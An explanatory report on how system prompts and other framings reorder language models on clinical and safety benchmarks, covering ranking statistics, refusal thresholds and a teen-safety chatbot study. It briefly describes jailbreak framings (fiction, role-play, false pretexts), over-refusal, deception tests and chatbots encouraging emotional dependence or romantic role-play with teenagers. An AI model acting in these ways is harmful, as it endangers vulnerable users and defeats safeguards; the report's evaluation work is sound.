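# How System Prompts Change the Ranking of Language Models on Clinical and Safety Benchmarks

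## System prompts, role prompts and how models are ranked

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before the conversation. Whoever deploys the model supplies it, and users normally don't see it. A clinic that builds a chat service on a general-purpose model might use one to state what the service is for, who its patients are and when to send them to a doctor. The model's answer to a patient then depends on both the system prompt and the patient's question.

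Hospitals, software developers and safety teams compare language models largely by their scores on standard tests. For each test, the tester chooses whether to use a system prompt and what it says. Changing the system prompt can shift different models' scores by different amounts, sometimes by enough to change which model comes first.

### Who gives the instructions

Developers' software usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields. An example in older documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pairs the system prompt "Respond only in Spanish." with the user message "Hello, Claude!" The user would get a greeting in Spanish without seeing the instruction that caused it.

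The separation matters because model developers want their models to give the two fields different weight. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) distinguished messages from the application's developer (a role formerly named "system") from messages by the end user, and used the role to determine which instruction takes priority in a conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic or physical harm, apply regardless of what a developer or user writes. Defaults apply only until someone states a preference. The model may adjust its tone and style based on context alone, but it needs an explicit instruction to depart from truthfulness or objectivity.

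Under this scheme, a benchmark that rewards a particular tone, length or degree of detail partly measures a default, which a developer can change with one line. A test of a hard rule should give the same result under any system prompt, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document.

### The kinds of framing

Researchers have varied more than the system prompt in the strict sense, so this report uses "framing" to mean the instructions and stated context around a question that itself stays the same. For example, the first five framings below could all surround a user's question about whether a headache that has lasted three days needs a doctor. The last framing needs a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

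| Framing | What might accompany the question |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Nothing |
| Generic assistant line | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Role prompt | "You are an emergency physician." |
| Description of the user | "The user is a trainee nurse." |
| Safety rules | "If symptoms could be serious, advise the user to seek care in person." |
| Jailbreak framing | A story, game or false pretext wrapped around a harmful request |

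An empty system prompt is also a framing. Developers who send bare questions through an API use the model with no system prompt, while people who use a company's consumer app get the model with that company's prompt.

A role prompt gives the model an identity, usually a professional one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends role prompts to developers for focusing the model's behaviour and tone, and adds that "even a single sentence makes a difference". Its sample prompt for working through medical records casts the model as an AI physician's assistant who helps doctors with diagnosis, which assigns a role and describes the audience in two short sentences. System prompts in real use often combine these elements, so an experimenter has to change them one at a time to learn which one changed a score.

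A jailbreak framing aims to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It usually appears in the user's message, since the attacker is usually a user. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 (released in July 2026), its reviewers found that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as a mockup, a piece of fiction or a role-play. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses "jailbreak" more broadly to mean any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including the filters and monitors that surround the model. Safety rules in a system prompt are meant to make the model refuse such requests, but Anthropic's older documentation warned that they don't offer complete protection.

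### From answers to a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers. For a model *m* under a framing *f*, the score on *N* items is an average:

S(m, f) = (1/N) × [h₁(m, f) + h₂(m, f) + … + h_N(m, f)]

Here each *h* is the mark for one answer. A multiple-choice answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and answers eligible for partial credit can score in between. A leaderboard ranks models by this score, nearly always for a single *f*. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, use a similar formula and describe the usual leaderboard as a "narrow slice" of what a model can do. A model that does well only under the chosen prompt can rank next to one that does well under every prompt, and the table doesn't show the difference.

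A program can easily score multiple-choice answers by comparing each letter with an answer key. Free-text answers need a grader, and because a large test produces thousands of them, researchers commonly use a judge model, which is a language model that grades the tested models' answers, often against a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. Judge models add variation to the scores, so Song and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests to rule out inconsistent grading as a cause of any shift.

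The scoring rule can change how models rank even when their answers stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a public test of health advice, and HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinicians' work. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the points on a rubric, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, the older GPT-5.6 Terra leads Astra by 58.7 to 56.9 on raw scores, but Astra leads by 58.3 to 57.0 after the adjustment. A system prompt that asked for brief answers would also affect answer length.

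### Clinical tests and safety tests

Clinical benchmarks differ in how freely the model can answer. In a triage test, the model reads a description of a patient and rates how urgently that person needs care on a short scale, so scoring is close to multiple choice. Tests of open-ended advice, such as HealthBench, accept any text and score it against a rubric.

Mental-health tests increasingly use whole conversations, with a second model playing the user. OpenAI adapts these conversations to the tested model's replies and reports the share of replies that comply with its policies. Anthropic bases its simulated users on specifications written by its policy experts, and counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. A conversation with one bad reply in ten would therefore score 90% under OpenAI's method but fail under Anthropic's.

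Safety benchmarks measure how often a model fulfils harmful requests. The share it fulfils under a given framing is called the attack success rate. Some developers report the complement, such as Anthropic's "harmless response rate", which is the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the harm, over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% without a system prompt, so about 3.7% of the requests succeeded.

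A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test, so the test is paired with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model declines. Any framing that makes a model more cautious can improve its test score but also raise its over-refusal rate, and readers can't see this tradeoff on a leaderboard that reports only one of the two measures.

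FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four models by how much it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Unlike an attack success rate, which describes a single framing, this cost describes a search over many framings.

### What developers disclose about the prompt

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 is unusually informative on system prompts because the company reports its main safety scores both through the API with no system prompt and on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the production prompt. Among the four models with both scores on harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 5 ranks third through the API and first on claude.ai.

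The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt. For models that can run with or without "thinking", the reasoning some models produce before they answer, the API scores pool both settings, but on claude.ai Opus 5 runs only with thinking on. Anthropic also does not print the prompt with the scores, so an outside group could not repeat the second configuration from the results alone.

Much of a product's safety behaviour can come from its system prompt. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them. A hospital that uses the same model through the API does not get those updates and would have to write its own. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or bad actors.

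The Astra card discloses more about prompts in some chapters than in others. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations without "system-level safeguards", which are protective layers around the model, but that term leaves open what instructions the model had. For the deception tests, the card states that OpenAI left out the standard developer prompt used in its own products. OpenAI also ran a set of simulated office tasks with and without written rules on when to ask the user for confirmation. The rules cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

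The health chapter gives scores to one decimal place, mean answer lengths and the exact length penalties, but it does not give a system prompt, which a reader choosing a model for a clinic would need. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench figures nineteen days after publication to correct a misconfiguration, without saying what it was.

FAR.AI tested its four models "under identical conditions", but its launch announcement does not state the system prompt either. Identical conditions are fair in that no model gets special treatment, but the results may not hold under different instructions, because the same instructions can help one model and hinder another.

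### Earlier work on prompt formats

Concern about unstable rankings began with changes much smaller than a new role. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) worked with MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects that most developers then quoted. In one experiment, they shuffled the order of the options in three subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), after editing by hand any question with options that referred to one another, such as "all of the above". Although the questions and correct answers stayed the same, five of the 11 models changed rank, with Yi-6b falling from third to ninth and Llama2-13b-chat rising from ninth to fifth.

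Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.564 on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Alzahrani and colleagues define their measure as tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but 0.564 is the ordinary tau calculated from their printed accuracies, where 12 of the 55 pairs of models switch order between the two rankings.

In a more extreme experiment on the full test, Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama2-7b had scored 41.8% on the ordinary version, the lowest of the eleven models. It scored 66.4%, the highest, when the correct answer was always at A, but only 23.4% when it was always at D. Llama2-13b lost 16 points at A and gained 17 at C. No real test keeps all its answers in one place, but the result shows that models favor particular positions or letters, and that these preferences differ from model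 to model. This suggests why an ordinary shuffle affects models unevenly.

Other wording changes hardly affected the rankings in the 2024 results. Removing the subject's name from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left the agreement between rankings above 0.9.

These experiments also have limited bearing on system prompts. They concerned the format of multiple-choice questions, and for the main results the software took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, without having it write a reply. The models, from phi-2 to Llama2-70b, are several generations old. The results don't show how a current model's clinical advice changes when a developer assigns it the role of a physician.

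Melanie Sclar and colleagues studied sensitivity to prompt formatting in 2023, and Moran Mizrahi and colleagues explicitly called for multi-prompt evaluation in 2024. Later researchers proposed estimating a distribution of scores across prompts instead of a single score. Song and colleagues applied the idea to system prompts. They kept the questions fixed and varied harmless instructions, such as to be cautious, to be brief or to answer only with the letter of the chosen option.

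## When a change of system prompt can reorder models

Song and colleagues ran 13 models under ten system prompts of this kind. The average score across all the models varied little, staying between 60.3 and 62.7, but some individual models' scores varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 63.3 under two of the prompts and 70.3 under another. Separating the changes that all models share from those specific to one model helps show when a ranking changes.

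### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians write the score of a model *m* under a framing *f* as a sum:

S(m, f) = μ + M(m) + F(f) + I(m, f) + e(m, f)

Here μ is the average score over all models and framings. M(m), the model effect, is how far the model's average lies above or below μ. F(f), the framing effect, is how much the framing raises or lowers the average score of all models. I(m, f), the model-by-framing interaction, is how much this framing raises or lowers this model's score beyond its average effect on all models. e(m, f) is noise, such as the difference in score between two runs of the same test.

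Now subtract the score of model B from the score of model A under the same framing:

S(A, f) − S(B, f) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [I(A, f) − I(B, f)] + [e(A, f) − e(B, f)]

Both μ and F(f) cancel, so a framing that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change their order. A framing can also change the order without changing the average score. For A and B to swap, the interaction and noise terms together must favor the weaker model by more than the gap between the two model effects. Even a large interaction may not reorder models that are far apart.

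Simple averaging can split any complete table of scores into these parts, but conclusions about untested framings need further assumptions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fits a similar equation to answers on individual questions and states three such assumptions: the effects add up, with interactions only between pairs of factors; the random effects are independent of one another and average zero; and the prompts are exchangeable, meaning each is an equally good way of measuring the same thing.

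System prompts can easily violate the last assumption. Messing keeps the answer format, scoring rule and level of reasoning constant across prompts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to mark language learners' writing, lets the role and output format vary but asks two experts to confirm that the versions are equivalent. "Be brief" and "Keep your answer short" would meet either standard, but a jailbreak framing and an empty system prompt would meet neither, and it is hard to say what an average over those two would measure. A narrow set of prompts also tends to produce small effects. Across the four wordings that Messing tried on MMLU, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

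Adding effects in percentage points works badly near 0% and 100%. Suppose a framing halves every model's odds of a correct answer. A model at 98% drops to 96%, and a model at 60% drops to 43%. Drops of 2 and 17 points look like a large interaction between framing and model, but no model can overtake another, because halving the odds for every model preserves their order. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends explicit statistical models for benchmarks. It uses a family of statistical models that can add effects on the log-odds scale, which avoids the problem.

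### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank reversal is a pair of models whose order differs between two conditions. In the invented scores below, each system prompt lowers the four models' average score by exactly four points, so the framing effect is the same for every prompt, but the models' order varies.

| | No system prompt | Be brief | Physician role | Safety rules | User is a nurse |
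|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 76 | 73 | 74 | 69 |
| Model B | 78 | 74 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| Model C | 74 | 70 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| Model D | 65 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| Order | A B C D | A B C D | B A C D | B A D C | B C A D |
| Reversed pairs | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's correlation | | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Kendall's tau counts the reversed pairs. Four models form six pairs, and in general *K* models form K(K − 1)/2. With *R* reversals among *P* pairs,

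τ = 1 − 2R/P

Under the physician role only A and B change places, so tau is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

Spearman's correlation uses the number of places *d* that each model moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [K(K² − 1)]

Squaring gives longer moves extra weight. Under the safety rules, all four models move one place, so the squares sum to 4. When the user is a nurse, A falls two places while B and C each rise one, so the squares sum to 6. Tau is the same in both cases because two pairs of models swap order in each.

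These formulas assume that no models tie. They also weight a swap at the bottom of the table the same as one at the top, where a buyer is more likely to notice it. On a leaderboard of four models, like FAR.AI's, tau can take only seven values, so a single swap lowers it by a third of a point.

Neither measure uses the size of the gaps between scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows why these gaps matter. Across versions of the prompt, the typical model's overall score varied by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of the 15 models. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones under every version. Models in the middle of the table, though, had such similar scores that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one of them several places.

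### The chance that two models swap

We can calculate how close two models have to be before a change of framing is likely to swap their ranks. Let *D* be the gap between their average scores over all the framings of interest. Under any one framing, each model's score differs from its own average. Part of that difference is common to all models and cancels when we compare them, so let *s* be the standard deviation of the rest.

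If the two models' departures are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the departures has variance 2s² and standard deviation s√2. The weaker model comes out ahead when this difference favors it by more than *D*. If the departures follow a normal distribution, the probability is

P(swap) = Φ(−D / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With s = 2 points and a gap of 2 points, the calculation is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. With a gap of 10 points it is about one in 5,000.

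| True gap (points) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 4% |

These are the chances that one framing gives a different order from the long-run averages. Two laboratories that each pick a framing at random will disagree more often, since either may get the unusual order. If each has a 24% chance of getting it, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36%.

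A longer table can have a high tau despite such swaps. For ten models spaced two points apart, with s = 2, the formula predicts about three reversed pairs out of 45 under a typical framing, which gives a tau of 0.87. Most of the reversals are between neighbors, and each pair of neighbors still has a 24% chance of appearing in the wrong order.

Song and colleagues' results give some idea of realistic values for *s*. The standard deviation of a model's score across their ten prompts ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. Because they publish only one score per model, prompt and test, this figure includes noise as well as interaction. It also includes the shared framing effect, which was small.

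Their two best models provide a check on the formula. Seed-1.6 averaged 81.87 (standard deviation 1.24) and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.13 (standard deviation 0.72), a gap of 1.74 points. Because the standard deviations differ, the square root of the sum of their squares replaces s√2, and the predicted chance of a swap is 11%. Gemini scored higher under two of the ten prompts. The independence assumption fails for this pair, because prompts that helped one model tended to hurt the other (the correlation between their scores is −0.82). Using the standard deviation of the difference itself, 1.88 points, raises the prediction to 18%. Ten prompts are too few to show which prediction is more accurate.

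Models that respond to prompts in similar ways swap places less often than the formula predicts. If their departures have a correlation of 0.5, the 24% chance of a swap in the example drops to 16%.

Asking more questions under the same framing reduces the noise in each score but does not shrink the interaction between model and prompt. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals ignored variation from the choice of prompt and judge model. As the number of questions grew, the intervals narrowed around a score specific to one setup, so they contained the true value less often.

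### Refusals and the refusal criterion

A system prompt can raise a model's refusal rate without improving its judgment, so safety scores need an extra step to separate the two. Signal detection theory provides a way to do this. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a jury example in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

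Applied to refusals, the theory treats each request as having some apparent harmfulness to the model, and the model as refusing when this exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests look more harmful on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *FA* (for "false alarm") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

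d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

where *z* is the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The refusal criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

The meaning of c's sign differs between papers. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the convention above for refusals, in which a positive c describes a permissive model. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to whether a model takes an action, so a positive c there describes a cautious model.

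Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and 5%. A developer then writes a stricter system prompt.

| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original prompt | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B, original prompt | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B, stricter prompt | 93% | 15% | 2.49 | −0.20 |
| A, stricter prompt, if c falls as far as B's | 97% | 40% | 2.12 | −0.82 |

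Under the original prompt, A refuses more harmful requests than B, although B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The stricter prompt lowers B's c by 0.60 and leaves its d' unchanged. If A's c barely changes, perhaps because A was already cautious, B overtakes A, refusing 93% of harmful requests to A's 90%. B's attack success rate falls from 20% to 7%, but it refuses three times as many harmless requests. If A's c also falls by 0.60, A still refuses more harmful requests than B (97% to 93%), but it also refuses two in five harmless ones.

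Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c, so B passes A on harmful requests once B's c has fallen by 0.44 more than A's. If c falls equally for every model, the order on harmful requests stays the same. The order can change if c shifts by different amounts across models, or if the prompt changes d'. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models and found that system prompts mainly shifted c.

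The formulas assume that apparent harmfulness is normally distributed in both groups, with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov doubt the equal spread in particular, and they point out that yes-or-no data cannot test either assumption. Testing them requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used the probabilities that three small open models assigned to their own answers to factual questions, and found that the ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.84, where 1 would mean equal spread. Those models were separating right answers from wrong ones, so the ratio could differ for refusals.

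Unequal spread could reverse the conclusion of the example. If the ratio is 0.6 and the stricter prompt again raises B's refusals of harmless requests to 15%, its refusals of harmful requests rise only to 89%, so B stays just behind A. The d' calculated with the standard formula would also fall from 2.49 to 2.25, although only the threshold had moved.

A check that does not depend on these assumptions is to count the requests the model newly refuses (a) and newly answers (b), separately for harmful and harmless requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports log[(a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)] for each set.

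Small tests are also a problem because z is infinite when a model refuses all or none of the requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. The correction limits d' to a maximum that depends on the length of the test. A model that makes no errors gets a d' of 3.4 on ten requests of each kind and 6.2 on 500 of each, so values from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

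### How many framings a ranking needs

If one framing can mislead, a tester can average each model's scores over several. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures how well the averages then separate the models. For *n* framings with one run under each,

G = V_M / [V_M + (V_I + V_e)/n]

where V_M is the variance of the model effects, V_I that of the interaction and V_e that of the noise. With variances of 16, 9 and 4, a single framing gives 16/29, or 0.55. Three framings give 0.79, five give 0.86 and ten give 0.92. The variance of the framing effect does not appear, since a shift that all models share does not affect their order.

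In this example, the interaction and noise together have a variance of 13, so s is 3.6 points, and two models with a true gap of 2 points swap ranks 35% of the time under one framing. Averaging over ten framings reduces s to 1.1 points and the chance of a swap to 11%. G is also the expected correlation between the scores from two separate draws of *n* framings. If all the effects are normal, a G of 0.55 for single framings corresponds to a tau of about 0.37 between two of them, with nearly a third of all pairs reversed.

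Adding framings raises G more than repeating runs does. Ten runs under one framing reduce only the noise and raise G from 0.55 to 0.63, and even unlimited runs could not raise it above 0.64. Ten framings with one run each raise it to 0.92 with the same total number of runs. Kishore's tutorial contains a similar case with simulated data, in which language models rate 120 pieces of writing. Agreement between repeated runs of one setup was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement. But G was only 0.74 when the choice of prompt and model counted as a source of error, and using five runs instead of one raised it to 0.78.

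The formula treats the tested framings as a random sample from a larger set, which suits a public leaderboard whose users will write many different system prompts. A hospital that has settled on one prompt needs to know how the models rank under that prompt, so the interaction is part of what it needs to measure. Adding V_I to the numerator gives (16 + 9)/29, or 0.86, for a single run. The same scores therefore indicate the ranking under the hospital's own prompt fairly well, and much better than they indicate the ranking under someone else's.

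G also depends on which models are compared. If the tester drops the weak models and V_M falls from 16 to 4, G for one framing falls from 0.55 to 0.24, even though no model has become more sensitive to prompts. A measured value of G is therefore specific to the models and framings tested. The formula also assumes that the models are independent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and warns that many were variants of a few base models. Treating these variants as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

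The variances are hard to estimate from a few prompts. Kishore's four prompts gave an estimated variance of 0.053 for differences in prompt severity, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends six to ten wordings instead.

Someone who requires models to reach a minimum score, such as 80% on a triage test, has to count the framing effect as error too, because a prompt that lowers every model's score by five points can put some of them below that minimum. For this, Kishore uses the dependability coefficient, which adds the framing variance to the error. If that variance were 25 in the example above, dependability for one framing would be 0.30, compared with a G of 0.55.

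Scores can be wrong even when G is high. In Kishore's simulation, the language models gave longer answers higher marks than human raters did. All the setups shared this bias, so the analysis counted it as a real difference between answers, which raised G.

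## Experiments that change only the system prompt

Researchers isolate the effect of a system prompt by running the same models on the same test and changing only the prompt. They have tested a prompt that describes a vulnerable user, harmless rewordings, rules about when to refuse, and an order never to admit ignorance. The rankings changed a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

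### A teen-aware prompt for 18 chatbots

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen et al., 2026) tested how chatbots treat users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about suicide risk, medical questions, loneliness and similar subjects. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting or declining an offer of help. This produced 983 versions of the 106 scenarios. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then rated each conversation against 22 safety criteria that the clinicians had helped develop, skipping any criterion for a situation that had not come up.

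Each of the 18 chatbots went through the scenarios twice, for 32,555 conversations in total. They had no system prompt the first time and a shared one the second time. The shared prompt included the user's age range and an instruction to pay extra attention to safety. Its specific rules were to explain that the chatbot is not human, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, encourage support from trusted people, refuse harmful requests, and direct a teenager in immediate danger to emergency or crisis help.

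The failure rate fell from 43.3% without the prompt to 24.9% with it, and every chatbot improved. Both rates are high partly because each scenario has about nine versions on average, and a chatbot that fails a criterion in any version fails it for the whole scenario. When Mock and colleagues scored the versions separately to compare teenagers who accept help with teenagers who decline it, the failure rates without the prompt were only 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively.

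The study does not calculate how well the two rankings agree. The rates and ranks below come from adding up the numbers of failed and applicable ratings that its appendix gives for each chatbot in three risk areas.

| Chatbot | Failures, no prompt | Rank | Failures, teen-aware prompt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 1 | 9.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 2 | 17.0% | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (extra-high effort) | 28.9% | 3 | 7.5% | 1 |
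| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 4 | 16.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 5 | 13.9% | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 32.9% | 6 | 17.2% | 7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 37.6% | 7 | 25.8% | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.2% | 8 | 28.8% | 12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal effort) | 40.1% | 9 | 14.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 10 | 20.0% | 8 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 49.1% | 11 | 25.8% | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.0% | 12 | 40.2% | 16 |
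| Grok 4.5 | 52.2% | 13 | 21.8% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.9% | 14 | 31.7% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60.8% | 15 | 40.8% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 16 | 43.6% | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 17 | 31.4% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4% | 18 | 35.5% | 15 |

The system prompt reverses the order of 26 of the 153 pairs of chatbots, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.66. The broad division into better and worse chatbots remains, since the six best without the prompt are all among the best seven with it. But first place goes from GPT-6.1 Sol to Muse Spark at extra-high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol leads by 14.9 points without the prompt and trails by 2.3 with it.

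A simple 95% margin of error, which treats the ratings as independent, is about 5 points for the first gap and 4 points for the second. Sol's lead without the prompt is larger than its margin, but the prompted results are too close to say which model is better. Only two of the 26 reversed pairs have a gap larger than its margin of error in both conditions. In those two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3 beats Gemini 4 Argon without the prompt, and both lose with it. Ratings from the same scenario are probably related, so the true margins may be wider.

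There is much stronger evidence that the prompt helped some chatbots more than others. The failure rate fell by 4.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 30.4 for Grok 4.5. If the prompt had helped all the chatbots equally, sampling error alone would have given the reductions a standard deviation of about 3 points, but their standard deviation was 7.6. The prompt reduced Sol's odds of failure to two thirds of their former value, compared with one fifth for Muse Spark at extra-high effort, so having few failures left to remove doesn't fully explain Sol's small gain.

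Some features of the design complicate the comparison. The simulated teenager responds to what the chatbot says, so each chatbot has a somewhat different conversation, and the number of applicable ratings ranges from 371 to 554. The table also ranks configurations, since the chatbots ran at different levels of reasoning effort. For example, the two Muse Spark entries are the same model, but they are 11 points apart without the prompt. Finally, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is also one of the tested models. Any constant leniency toward its own answers would affect its rank in both columns but would largely cancel out of the change between them.

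### Where the prompt changed the order most

The overall tau hides large differences between the three risk areas.

| Risk area | Failures, no prompt | Failures, teen-aware prompt | Reversed pairs (of 153) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 47.4% | 32.0% | 19 | 0.75 |
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 37.1% | 24.5% | 26 | 0.66 |
| AI identity and relational safety | 51.8% | 14.3% | 54 | 0.29 |

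Relational safety has only two criteria: the chatbot should not form a romantic or sexual relationship with the teenager, and it should not encourage emotional dependence. Without the prompt, Grok 4.5 fails 64.5% of the time and ranks 15th, while Mistral Large 4 fails 19.1% of the time and ranks second. With the prompt, Grok 4.5 fails 5.6% of the time and ranks fifth, while Mistral Large 4 fails 10.4% of the time and ranks ninth. Someone choosing between the two from the unprompted results would see a 45-point advantage for Mistral that one paragraph of instructions removes. Grok's new 4.8-point advantage is within sampling error.

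The low tau for relational safety is partly noise, because each chatbot has only 64 to 110 ratings in this area, compared with 180 to 287 for acute harm. But the failure rate also fell furthest in relational safety, and the prompt addresses the scored behavior most directly there. Relational safety also accounts for most of Muse Spark's rise to first place. At extra-high effort, Muse Spark's failures fell from 134 without the prompt to 33 with it, and the relational failures among them fell from 59 to three.

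Counting only failures makes the improvement look more complete than it was. On emotional dependence, failures fell from 54% to 15%, but partial passes rose from 42% to 67%, so full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. A leaderboard that counted only full passes would show a much smaller effect and might rank the models differently.

### Default behaviour and response to instructions

A safety score can reflect both a model's default behaviour and its response to instructions. Default behaviour is what the model does without instructions for the situation, and response to instructions is how that behaviour changes when it receives them. GPT-6.1 Sol avoids most of the failures by default, and the prompt adds little, while Muse Spark avoids them mainly when told to. Their failure rates with the prompt are nearly the same, so those rates alone don't show how much each model depends on the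 prompt.

The prompt's origin may also have affected how much each model improved. Mock and colleagues based it on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, and OpenAI's two models improved the least, by 4.2 and 7.4 points. OpenAI may already train its models to follow those principles, in which case the prompt mostly repeated what they already do. The study can't confirm this because it used only one teen-aware prompt. Testing a second prompt based on another company's rules would help.

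Instructions worked best for behavior that a chatbot can simply stop. Failures on the romantic and sexual boundary fell from 26% to 5%, and failures for helping with substance misuse fell from 56% to 22%. But the failure rate for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. To pass, a chatbot has to recognize a danger that the teenager has not mentioned outright, and an instruction to put safety first does not list the signs. Even with the prompt, chatbots also failed the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time.

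The chatbots' reasoning gives a possible explanation. Nine of them save the text they produce before answering, and a second judge model checked whether this text identified the risk and planned the required response. Replies failed 66% of the time when the text didn't identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the criterion required, and 14% when it did both. The cases where a model identifies the risk and plans well may be easier, so these figures don't show that planning caused the better replies. They do fit the pattern above, since a system prompt can supply a plan more easily than the ability to identify a risk.

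Instructions can also protect against pressure from the user. Without the prompt, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. The prompt reduced that difference to 1.6 points. It helped much less with mental health diagnosis. When a teenager kept pushing after the chatbot had set a limit, diagnosis failures rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and 9.9 points with it.

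Other child-safety tests use the same two conditions. KORA, an open-source benchmark, runs each model first without a system prompt and then with a child-aware one. One developer changed model providers because of its KORA results, and reran the benchmark after revising its own system prompt. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes a test built on KORA, with 18 models and 1,380 scenarios. In this test too, the child-aware prompt improved every model in every risk category. Scores stayed low on some subjects, including requests to hide self-injury and signs that a child was preparing for suicide. Some of the largest gains were in the suicide category as a whole, so the larger study may have found no improvement on indirect suicide risk only because the child never mentions suicide in those cases.

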